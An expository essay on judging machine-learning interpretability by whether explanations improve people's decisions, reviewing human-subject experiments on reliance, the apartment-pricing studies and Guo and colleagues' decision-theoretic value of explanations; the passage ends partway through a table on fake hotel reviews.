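# Judging interpretability by whether people decide better: the argument, and why the experiments are hard to run and repeat

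## Testing an explanation by the decisions people make with it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system produces its outputs. One way to test for it is to give people the system and see whether they make better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work through a medical example with all the parts such a test needs. A physician must decide whether to send a patient for a biopsy, an invasive procedure, without knowing whether the patient has the disease. The physician has a chest radiograph and a risk score. The score is the prediction of a model, a program that has learned from past cases to guess from a patient's data whether the disease is present. The physician may also get an explanation, which is information about the model's behaviour beyond its prediction, such as a map of the image regions that raised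 the score or the most similar earlier patient. The biopsy decision is the downstream task, the job for which the physician uses the system.

If physicians who see the explanation send more of the sick patients to biopsy, and fewer of the healthy ones, than physicians who see only the score, the explanation was useful to them. Machine-learning researchers have often concluded from such usefulness that the physicians must have understood something. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) summarize this reasoning in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*: if a system is useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, it "must be somehow interpretable".

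They were describing one of two habits in their field, which was to infer that people understand a model from the fact that it is useful. The other was to declare some class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then look for the most accurate model in that class. They thought both habits relied on knowing interpretability when one sees it. They considered this reasonable as a first check but useless for comparison, since it gives no way to decide whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that uses few typical examples. Inferring understanding from usefulness is also open to objection, because a person can make better decisions simply by copying an accurate model.

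Doshi-Velez and Kim think many systems need no explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code can go without one because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. People need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from the system. For instance, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so a person who can follow its reasoning serves as a check on the unlisted cases. The physician can provide this check, and may also have seen things in the patient that were not included in the model's data.

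### Real tasks, simplified tasks, and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. *Position* (2026), a call for firmer foundations in explainability research, still uses these levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with its real users doing the real task. For the biopsy model, that means physicians making diagnoses, perhaps on a shortened version of the task so that more of them will agree to take part. For a program that gives homework hints, it means checking whether students do better on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a demanding comparison with how well people do when other people write the explanations. Application-grounded evaluation is the most expensive kind, since experts are costly and hard to find, but it gives the most direct evidence because it measures what the system is meant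 to achieve. They claimed it gives "strong evidence of success", which is more careful than the premise they had reported.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people but simplifies the task, usually so that laypeople can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) simplified the task almost as far as possible. They told participants that a machine-learning system had studied aliens and worked out which foods or medicines suited them. The explanation was a small set of if-then rules that the researchers wrote by hand. Participants had to work out a recommendation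 from the rules, check a recommendation against them, or say whether a changed observation would make the recommendation wrong.

On a real task, people bring their own knowledge and their own sense of the risk, and the experimenter cannot easily separate these from the effect of the explanation. Lage and colleagues controlled for this by using fictional aliens, whose needs no participant could know in advance. They could then vary one property of the rules at a time, and they found that newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, for both foods and medicines. Their experiment cannot show whether a radiologist would have trouble with the same things, and they call real-world tasks the ultimate goal.

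Studies with laypeople are cheap by comparison. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which studied explanations in a planning tool, kept data from 131 people recruited online. Each session took an estimated 30 to 35 minutes and paid £4.20 plus a bonus of up to £5, so those participants cost between about £550 and £1,205 before fees. Laypeople can't stand in for doctors deciding on a biopsy, but for some other decisions little is lost by using them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) tested highlighted words and a short written account as ways of explaining why a program had flagged a product review as fake. Its 166 participants stood in for online shoppers, and all of them had shopped online.

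Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher picks a measurable property as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This requires only computing time and no ethics approval. It can show that a method produces shorter explanations, but not that shorter explanations help anyone, so Doshi-Velez and Kim reserved it mainly for properties already tested with people, methods too immature to test, and cases where an experiment would be unethical.

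Few papers on explainable AI report testing their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large literature database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They could confirm a study with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. This figure is probably too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and a paper can include an experiment without mentioning it there. An earlier survey that they cite covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found evaluation with users in one out of five, which would still leave most claims that an explanation helps people untested on people.

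When researchers do recruit participants, they seldom recruit experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 20 of them used novices.

### The basic experiment

An experiment on the biopsy model would use past patients whose true diagnoses the researchers know, and would compare up to four conditions, or arms. In the first arm, physicians decide alone. In the second, the model decides alone, which requires no participants, only its predictions on the same patients. In the third, physicians see the model's prediction, and in the fourth, they see both the prediction and the explanation.

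Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran all four with a simpler task. Online workers read 50 beer reviews and judged whether each was positive or negative. Some had no help. Others saw the model's answer and its confidence, which is its own estimate of how likely it was to be right. Another group also saw the words that had most influenced the answer, highlighted in the text. The researchers randomly assigned about 100 people to each group. The table gives the average accuracy in each comparison.

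| Comparison | Question it answers | Beer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone against person alone | Which is more accurate without the other? | 84% against 82% |
| Person with prediction against person alone | Does the model help people? | 89% against 82% |
| Person with prediction and explanation against person with prediction | Does the explanation add anything? | 88% against 89%, no significant difference |
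| Person with prediction against the better of the two alone | Do person and model together beat both? | 89% against 84% |

Only the third comparison tests the explanation itself. Guo and colleagues call its result the behavioural value of an explanation, which is the difference between how well people perform with it and without it, everything else being equal. A researcher who left out the prediction-only arm would have compared 88% with 82% and credited the explanations with a six-point gain, even though the workers did just as well with the prediction alone.

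An experiment without a model-alone arm can't show whether the model would have done better without the people. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies in which people did better with an explained prediction than unaided, and in all eight the model alone would have done better still. In one of them, on spotting deceptive reviews, people alone scored 51%, people with the model 75%, and the model alone 87%.

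Their own 84% comes from 50 reviews they chose so that the model's accuracy would be close to that of unaided workers, which left room for each to correct some of the other's mistakes. They also paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the model every time. The experiment therefore measures what explanations add when person and model are about equally accurate and the person has a reason to think. It gives little evidence about how often that situation occurs.

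### Reliance, overreliance and complementary performance

Researchers measure reliance, which is how far a person follows the system's recommendation, because average accuracy does not show what people did with the advice. For example, a physician who planned to send a patient home but orders a biopsy after seeing a high risk score has relied on the model. Raees and Papangelis stress that reliance is behaviour an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone who has little trust in a system may still rely on it because they have to use it.

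Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting the system's advice when it is right.

To count these errors, experimenters usually have the participant decide alone, show the advice, and let the participant decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four cases. If the person was right and the advice wrong, switching is overreliance and keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first decision is an error. When the first decision already agrees with the advice, the experiment can't measure reliance, because the person might have given the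 same final answer without the advice.

The rates depend on what the researcher divides by. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered quiz-style questions with AI help, reports that the advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and that teams missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from it. When several AI systems gave the same wrong answer, the share of teams misled rose above 10%. The rates also depend on how overreliance is defined. Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of wrong advice, while the four-case scheme includes only cases where the person was right to begin with, so rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

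Complementary performance means that a person and a system together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that achieved this on one task but not on another. In sorting images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the model 73%, and people with the model 69%. The model helped people on both tasks, but on the hotel reviews it was more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the model, which would fit both results.

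The lack of a complementary gain matters less when the model isn't allowed to decide alone. If law or ethics requires a physician to make the decision, an improvement over the unaided physician is worth having even if the model alone would score higher.

### Human factors

Long before machine-learning researchers ran such experiments, the field of human factors was studying what happens when a person has to work with, and answer for, an automatic system. Human factors, also called ergonomics, studies how people interact with the other parts of a system, and uses the findings to design equipment and jobs that suit them. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) traces the field to the design and use of aircraft in the Second World War. *Human Factors* (2024), from the psychologists' society SIOP, gives the same period and describes the early aim as designing machines to fit people. Because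 factories and cockpits were automated early, the field soon had to consider how people could understand automation. By the 1980s, computers were running chemical processes and parts of flight, with an operator standing by in case something went wrong.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". She was asking for interpretability so that operators could do their job. If they had to check the details, she wrote, the computer would have to use methods and criteria they could follow, at a speed they could follow, even where other methods were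 technically more efficient.

Ibrahim and colleagues trace overreliance and underreliance to what Parasuraman and Riley, writing on automation in 1997, called misuse and disuse. Automation researchers had also compared how people performed with and without a machine's help. Bainbridge cites a study that Ephrath reported in 1980, in which operators performed worse with the computer's aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

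## Whether better decisions show that people understand

When physicians make better biopsy decisions with an explanation, a researcher who concludes that they understood the model relies on three premises:

1. People decided better with the explanation than without it.
2. The explanation caused the improvement.
3. It caused the improvement by helping people understand the model.

These premises imply that people can understand the model when they have the explanation. The argument has the same form when the researcher simplifies the model instead of explaining it. A well-run experiment can establish the first two premises, although both are easier to get wrong than they look. An experiment that records only how well people decided does not support the third.

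### What counts as better, and what caused it

Whether the physicians decided better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Guo and colleagues score a biopsy as 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, and they score leaving the patient alone as ε, a value between 0 and 1. Compared with leaving the patient alone, a justified biopsy gains 1 − ε and a needless one loses ε. If an explanation leads physicians to biopsy 10 more sick patients and 20 more healthy ones, their total score changes by 10(1 − ε) − 20ε, or 10 − 30ε. That is a gain of 4 points if ε is 0.2, but a loss of 5 if ε is 0.5. Researchers who report accuracy have in effect set ε to 0.5, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is reasonable for beer reviews but doubtful for a serious disease.

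If people randomly assigned to see an explanation decide better than people who don't see one, the explanation made the difference, but its content may not have. An explanation also puts more on the screen, takes time to read and can make the system look competent. Random highlighting has improved people's decisions, which is a reason to include a group that sees a placebo explanation containing no real information about the model.

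### The same accuracy from copying and from judgement

The third premise is harder to test, as an example shows. A person answers yes/no questions and is right 65% of the time. A model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong when the person is wrong. Out of 2,000 cases, both are right on 1,105 and both are wrong on 105. They disagree on the other 790. Because there are only two answers, one of them must be right in each of these cases, and the model is right in 595 and the person in 195.

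The person's final accuracy depends on how they settle those 790 disagreements. If they see only the prediction and follow it half the time, whether or not it is right, they get 395 of the disagreements right. Adding the 1,105 cases that both got right gives 1,500 out of 2,000, or 75%.

An explanation might lead people to follow the model on 80% of disagreements, again whether or not it is right. They would then gain 476 of the 595 cases where the model was right and keep 39 of the 195 where they were right themselves, raising their accuracy to 81%. A different explanation might lead them to follow the model on 60% of the disagreements where it is right and only 20% of those where it is wrong. They would then gain 357 cases and keep 156, which also brings their accuracy to about 81%.

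| What people see | Follow the model when it is right | Follow the model when it is wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Prediction and an explanation that makes them defer | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Prediction and an explanation that helps them discriminate | 60% | 20% | 81% |

Accuracy alone doesn't show which of these two accounts is right. People who deferred more may have done so because the explanation looked impressive, and they would have scored 85% by deferring every time. By following the model, they also made 156 errors that they would have avoided alone, compared with 39 for the people who discriminated between its right and wrong answers.

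The overall rate of reliance is no better a guide. People who discriminated followed the model on 396 of the 790 disagreements, and people who saw only the prediction followed it on 395, so a researcher looking only at that rate would conclude that the explanation had changed nothing. The difference appears only in the separate rates for right and wrong advice.

People who can tell a model's correct answers from its mistakes may still not understand the model. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a person might know about a case: the true answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is mistaken. They looked at 32 papers that measured understanding in experiments with people, and found that every quantitative measure concerned one of these three. The most common measure was how well people did the task with the model's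 help.

When a physician can see a model's prediction in a yes/no case, knowing the true answer is equivalent to knowing whether the model is mistaken. If the model's answer is yes, a physician who thinks it is mistaken must think the answer is no. So a physician who correctly overrules the model may have noticed something wrong with how it reached its answer, or may have just looked at the patient and reached a different one, which requires no knowledge of the model. Chen and colleagues point out that experimental data cannot show which happened unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

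An explanation can also improve decisions by teaching people about the subject. Chen and colleagues discuss a program for detecting fake hotel reviews that highlighted the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. It did so because the fake reviews in that data set came from paid writers describing hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out learns something about the model, but also learns how invented reviews differ from real ones, and could use that knowledge without the model.

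### People who could predict the model and did not decide better

People may understand a model even when an explanation of it does not improve their decisions. The best evidence for this comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues report four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

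Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The simpler version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it priced a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet at $840,000. The other version used these two features and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which displayed the amounts it added and subtracted, while others saw a "black box" that showed only the price. The researchers built the two versions to give the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments in the experiment, so any difference between groups came from how the model looked rather than how well it predicted prices.

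The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments and seeing their real prices, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The table gives the average results for the first ten of the twelve, which were ordinary apartments.

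| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

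People who saw the clear model with two features were much better at guessing what prices it would predict. But they did not follow it significantly more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, and their own estimates were about as accurate. Following it more closely would have helped, because participants on average did worse than the model. The clear model with eight features was the hardest to predict. People who saw it also made slightly worse estimates, by at most $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

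In an earlier version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treated a small error in guessing the price the model would predict as a sign that people understood how the model worked. By that standard, the people who saw the clear two-feature model understood it best, but they did not make better decisions.

A pilot for the third experiment suggests that these people had learned something from the model and were not only doing arithmetic with the numbers on the screen. In the pilot, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model or its prediction. Those who had seen the clear two-feature model on earlier apartments made initial estimates closer to its prediction. The researchers suspect that they had learned the value of a bathroom and a square foot and were using these amounts in their own estimates.

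The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a large mistake by the model. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overprices such apartments because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model priced it less accurately than people who had none, and those with a clear model did worse than those with a black box.

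The other apartment, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million. Estimates averaged $1.48 million and $1.38 million in the two groups with clear models, and $1.36 million and $1.25 million in the two with black boxes. People who could see how the model worked corrected it less. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble typical American ones, produced the same pattern for this apartment.

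In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers measured what fraction of the distance to the model's price each person moved. This fraction again did not differ significantly between people who saw the clear two-feature model and people who saw the eight-feature black box, but this time people with clear models were no worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

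Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. The first is that a screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing a strange layout, and participants in the third experiment had already looked at every apartment without those numbers. The second is that people in the first two experiments could still see their guess of the model's price when they gave their own estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model could guess well, so the number they saw was high. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed too low. If seeing this low guess helped them price the apartment better, their improvement came from being wrong about the model.

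In the fourth experiment, 800 participants did not guess the model's price, and half of them saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the average estimate for the invented apartment was $1.43 million with the clear model and $1.32 million with the black box. With the warning, it was $1.27 million for both, so the warning removed the harm from the clear model. Because that harm had returned even without the guesses, the guesses cannot be the whole explanation for it.

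The warning contained no information about how the model worked, yet it helped people correct the model's mistakes, even when the model was a black box. This is also evidence against the third premise, since people can improve on a model just by paying more attention to the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that correcting a mistake does not show that a person understood why the model made it.

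These experiments were short and tested laypeople using simple models in a single domain. On ordinary apartments, people could do well by following the model, so knowing how it worked was of little use to them. The results leave open whether clear models help in other settings, but they show that people can learn to predict a model without making better decisions.

### What people already know about the task

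Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such results. Most methods compute explanations from the model alone. If the model's prediction is the best it can make from the input, such an explanation adds no information about the true answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task then can't do better than accept the prediction.

They prove that an explanation can help people work out a model's prediction when they cannot see it. They also prove that once people can see the prediction, an explanation cannot help them find the true answer or tell whether the model is mistaken any better than the prediction alone, unless they have some knowledge of the task. Without such knowledge, complementary performance is therefore impossible on tasks where people do not already know the answers.

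Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but cannot read any human language. The explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model puts texts containing this string of symbols under sports, so it gets better at predicting the model's output, a task called forward simulation. But it cannot tell whether "basketball" is a good reason to call something sports, so its own decisions do not improve. A researcher who ran an experiment with the alien might wrongly conclude from this lack of improvement that the explanation was hard to understand.

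People can use what they know to judge whether a model uses relevant information and whether it uses that information in the right way. They might object, for example, when a model uses race to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated. These judgements help only if they are correct. Someone who dismissed "Chicago" as irrelevant to detecting fake reviews would have ignored a useful clue.

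The theorems set a limit on what a perfectly rational person could gain. Real people often reject good advice, so an explanation could still improve their decisions by persuading them to follow the model more often, as in the example where they follow it on 80% of disagreements. This can raise their accuracy only as far as the model's, which they could have reached without any explanation by copying every prediction.

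Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who judged from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Participants saw a prediction and an explanation of which attribute had mattered most to it. The researchers had made up both the prediction and the explanation. For 106 participants, the attributes were labelled only A and B, so these participants could hardly use what they knew about incomes. They agreed with the prediction 71% of the time, compared with 54% for participants who saw the real labels.

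Of the participants who saw the real labels, 70 believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When a prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the difference came from the explanation. However, the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly validate their theorems. It supports the narrower point that people's existing beliefs affect how they respond to an explanation. It also shows that an explanation can increase agreement by matching those beliefs, which is different from helping people find the model's mistakes.

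### Whether usefulness is enough

One reply is that understanding a system is just being able to use it and correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues lean towards this view. They describe interpretability as a latent property, one that nobody can observe directly, and hold that people's behaviour must define what is interpretable. If they are right, the third premise requires something beyond behaviour, and no such thing exists.

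Their own results make this view difficult to apply. People found the clear two-feature model the easiest to predict, but they followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box, and in three of the four experiments clear models made a large mistake harder to catch. Whether people count as understanding a model would therefore depend on which of these abilities a researcher picked as the definition. The view is more plausible if understanding requires a range of abilities. But then people who follow the model on 80% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, do not count as understanding it, because they have become no better at correcting it. So on this version of the reply too, greater accuracy does not show that people understand.

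A more radical reply is that usefulness was always the aim, so nobody needs to infer understanding from it. Guo and colleagues take this position, treating an explanation as valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions. They also mention a "pragmatic turn" in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, towards judging methods by whether they improve performance on a concrete task. One attraction of this approach is that a hospital that wants fewer missed diagnoses can count them without settling what its physicians have understood. Guo and colleagues add that a result on a task is hard to interpret unless researchers have first worked out how much improvement was possible.

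Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also judges explanations by their purpose. He cites Krishnan's (2020) view that words such as "interpretability" have no precise meaning and hide the real goals, which include safety and avoiding discrimination. In his own account, a researcher must say what needs explaining, to whom and why before choosing a method. This makes it a mistake to call a system understandable without saying for whom. An explanation that helps a physician decide on a biopsy may not help the patient or the engineer who maintains the model.

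But Buchholz thinks the purpose of an explanation is to change what somebody believes or understands, so he does not replace understanding with usefulness. He gives the example of Anne, who thinks a bank refused her a loan because she earns too little, when the real reason is that two digits of her salary were swapped on her application. If she learns this from an explanation, the explanation has achieved its purpose, even if she never applies for another loan and so never makes a better decision because of it.

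The main objection to relying on usefulness is that experiments can only measure it on cases someone has chosen. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations because they cannot list in advance every way a system might fail. Guo and colleagues calculate the value of an explanation as an average over cases, using probabilities estimated from past data. A kind of case that never appears in the data has no weight in that average, however serious a mistake on it would be. Guo and colleagues allow for uncertainty about how to score decisions by checking many scoring rules at once, but that does not add the missing cases. If researchers could collect every case that mattered, they could test the model on all of them and would have much less need for anyone to understand it.

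In the apartment experiments, for example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wanted an unusual apartment that both versions of their model would misprice by the same large amount, but their sales data contained none. They read the model and saw that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, so they invented a small apartment with three. Testing the model on any sample of those sales would have missed this case. The clear model helped the researchers, who were looking for its weaknesses, but it made participants in the same experiments worse at noticing one.

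Someone who defends judging interpretability by its usefulness can answer that finding a model's weaknesses is also a task. Researchers could ask people to name inputs on which the model will fail, and then check. This would test understanding better than pricing apartments does, since people could not easily succeed by copying the model or by looking harder at a case someone else had picked. The test would still cover only failures that researchers can check, and success on those is a reason to expect success on others but not a guarantee.

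The strongest reply is that doing well on a task is evidence of understanding but not proof. Its strength depends on how likely people would have been to do as well without understanding anything. In the example with 2,000 cases, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 81% is weak evidence, because people could achieve it by deferring to the model more often. Stronger evidence is that they followed the model less when it was wrong and more when it was right, since deferring more would have raised both rates. Even then, they might have been paying closer attention or have learned something about the subject, so the researcher needs a measure that depends on knowing the model, such as how well people predict what it will do with a new input.

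Researchers can conclude from better decisions that people probably understand a model well enough for this job, on cases like the ones tested, only if they show four things. People must have decided better by a stated measure of payoff, and a placebo explanation must have helped them less. They must also have become better at telling when to follow the model, and be able to predict how it will behave on cases they have not seen, including some on which it fails. If nobody tested their predictions, researchers can still say that the explanation improved their decisions, which may be all a hospital wants to know.

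If people's decisions don't improve, that is evidence against understanding only when they had room to improve and knew enough about the subject to use what they learned. Even then, the evidence is weak if they can predict well what the model will do, as the people who saw the clear two-feature model could.

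## How much explanations could improve decisions, and how much they have

An explanation can only help people whose decisions could be better, and researchers can estimate how much better before they test the explanation on anyone. Guo and colleagues do this by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. A task is a poor test of an explanation's benefits if the ideal decision-maker would gain little from knowing more about each case. If the ideal decision-maker would gain a lot but people gain nothing, either the explanation is bad or people have trouble using it.

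### What a piece of information is worth

Guo and colleagues define a decision task as having four parts: the actions a person can choose, the possible states of the world, the payoff for each action in each state, and the prior, which is the probability of each state before the person knows anything about the case. In the biopsy example, the actions are to order a biopsy or not, and the states are disease and no disease. Suppose that 30% of patients have the disease and that the payoffs are the same as before, with ε at 0.5. A biopsy then scores 1 or 0, and leaving the patient alone scores 0.5.

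A physician who knows only these figures has to treat all patients alike. Ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.3 on average, and ordering none scores 0.5. The ideal agent chooses the better policy, so its score without any information about the patient, written R(∅), is 0.5.

Suppose the radiograph can show a sign that appears in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 are sick and 240 of those show the sign, as do 70 of the 700 healthy patients. Of the 310 patients with the sign, 77% are sick. Of the 690 without it, 9% are sick. A biopsy therefore scores 0.77 on average for a patient with the sign and 0.09 for a patient without it, while leaving a patient alone scores 0.5. The ideal agent orders biopsies for the 310 patients with the sign, scoring 240 points, and leaves the other 690 alone, scoring 345. The total is 585 points, or 0.585 per patient, so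 the sign is worth 0.585 − 0.5 = 0.085.

The general formula for the ideal agent's score with a signal V is:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)

Here v is what the agent sees, and p(v) is how often it sees v. The probability of state s given v is p(s | v), and u(a, s) is the payoff for action a in state s. The agent takes the best action for each v, and R(V) is its average payoff. The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅). Unlike any physician, the agent knows all the probabilities exactly, so nobody with the same signal can do better on average than R(V).

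Information is worth something only if it changes what the agent does. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.8, the sign would be worth nothing, because the agent would not order a biopsy even for patients with the sign (0.77 is less than 0.8). The sign would also be worth nothing if leaving a patient alone scored 0.05, because the agent would order a biopsy for everyone.

### Why an ideal agent has no use for an explanation

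Programs usually compute an explanation from the model's input and its prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who already has both gains nothing from it. If X is the information about the case, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof uses a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more informative. Anyone who has the radiograph and the risk score could in principle run the explanation program themselves, so its output adds no information. The model likewise computes the risk score from the radiograph, so an ideal agent with the whole radiograph doesn't need the score either.

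Explanations can help people only if people fail to get everything they could from the information in front of them. Guo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. One is that people perceive the case imperfectly. A physician might, for example, order biopsies for 70% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. These figures would fit someone who looks for the right sign but overlooks it in about 13% of the radiographs that show it, and thinks they see it in about 1% of those that don't. This physician would score 0.57, and a heatmap that drew attention to the sign could raise the score to 0.585.

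People may also read the case correctly but choose badly because they are short of time. An explanation may then help them decide how far to trust the prediction, for instance by letting them check whether the features that most influenced it are ones they would consider important. Someone with no knowledge of the task can't make this check, as Chen and colleagues also found, so the explanation would have to show directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

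The proof assumes that the agent has all the information the model had. If the model used laboratory results that the physician never opened, an explanation that mentions them adds information. "Human limitation" is also a broad category here, because the ideal agent knows how often every kind of patient is sick. A physician who learns something from a similar earlier patient counts as limited, even if they could otherwise have learned it only from a very large data set.

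### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ceilings, which a researcher can calculate before testing the explanation, from the gain that people actually make.

| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | R(X) − R(∅) | What an ideal agent could gain from the information about each case |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | How much of that information people's own decisions lack |
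| Behavioural | B − B₀ | How much people's average payoff changes when they get the explanation |

A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, B for their average payoff with it, and B₀ for their average payoff without it.

The theoretical value depends on the task, not on the explanation. In the biopsy example it is 0.085. Guo and colleagues consider this dependence on the task an advantage, because it leads researchers to look first for a task in which telling cases apart matters.

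To calculate R(A), a researcher gives the ideal agent only the physician's decisions. The agent knows how reliable these are and can correct for bad habits, so R(A) measures how much information the decisions contain, even if the physician uses it poorly. For the physician who orders biopsies for 70% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, the agent can do no better than copy each decision, and R(A) is 0.57. The most that could still be gained is 0.585 − 0.57 = 0.015. A researcher who planned an experiment to detect a gain of 0.085 would be looking for an effect more than five times the maximum possible.

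People can gain more than these ceilings if they start out doing worse than they would with no information. A physician who ordered a biopsy for everyone would score 0.3. An explanation that persuaded them to order none would raise the score to 0.5, a gain of 0.2 on a task where the theoretical value is 0.085. Guo and colleagues see such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling the physician how common the disease is would have helped just as much.

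The ceilings are too low if physicians know something that isn't in the data, such as how ill the patient looked. Guo and colleagues check for this by scoring the agent twice, once when it has only the data and once when it also has the physicians' decisions. If the decisions raise the score, the physicians must have known something extra, and the higher score becomes the ceiling.

Radiographs and texts pose a different problem. Every radiograph in a data set is unique, so an agent that memorized the data would know every diagnosis and score perfectly. Guo and colleagues therefore sort similar cases into groups and tell the agent only which group a case belongs to. They accept a grouping only if the agent does nearly as well on held-out cases as on the cases used in the calculation.

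They tried the method on a public collection of hospital records and chest radiographs. The disease was heart dysfunction, and leaving a patient alone again scored 0.5. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the agent's score with no information. They compared four explanations. Two, LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The other two each showed a similar patient, one for whom the model had made the same prediction and one for whom it had made a different prediction. Without the radiograph, the agent learned more from the similar patients than from LIME or SHAP, but it learned far less from any of the explanations than from the radiograph.

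The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained almost no useful information. But Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying a rule to old radiology reports. No physician made them, so the result may reflect the rule more than what physicians know.

### Fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments, one in which explanations had helped people and one in which they had not. Lai and Tan (2018) reported the first in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from a travel website and half invented by paid writers. A simple model learned from 80% of these reviews and classified 87% of the other 320 correctly.

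Each online worker then judged 20 of the 320 reviews, after seeing three practice examples. Workers earned five cents per review and a 40% bonus for each correct answer. Each condition had 80 workers. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model, but didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
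| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

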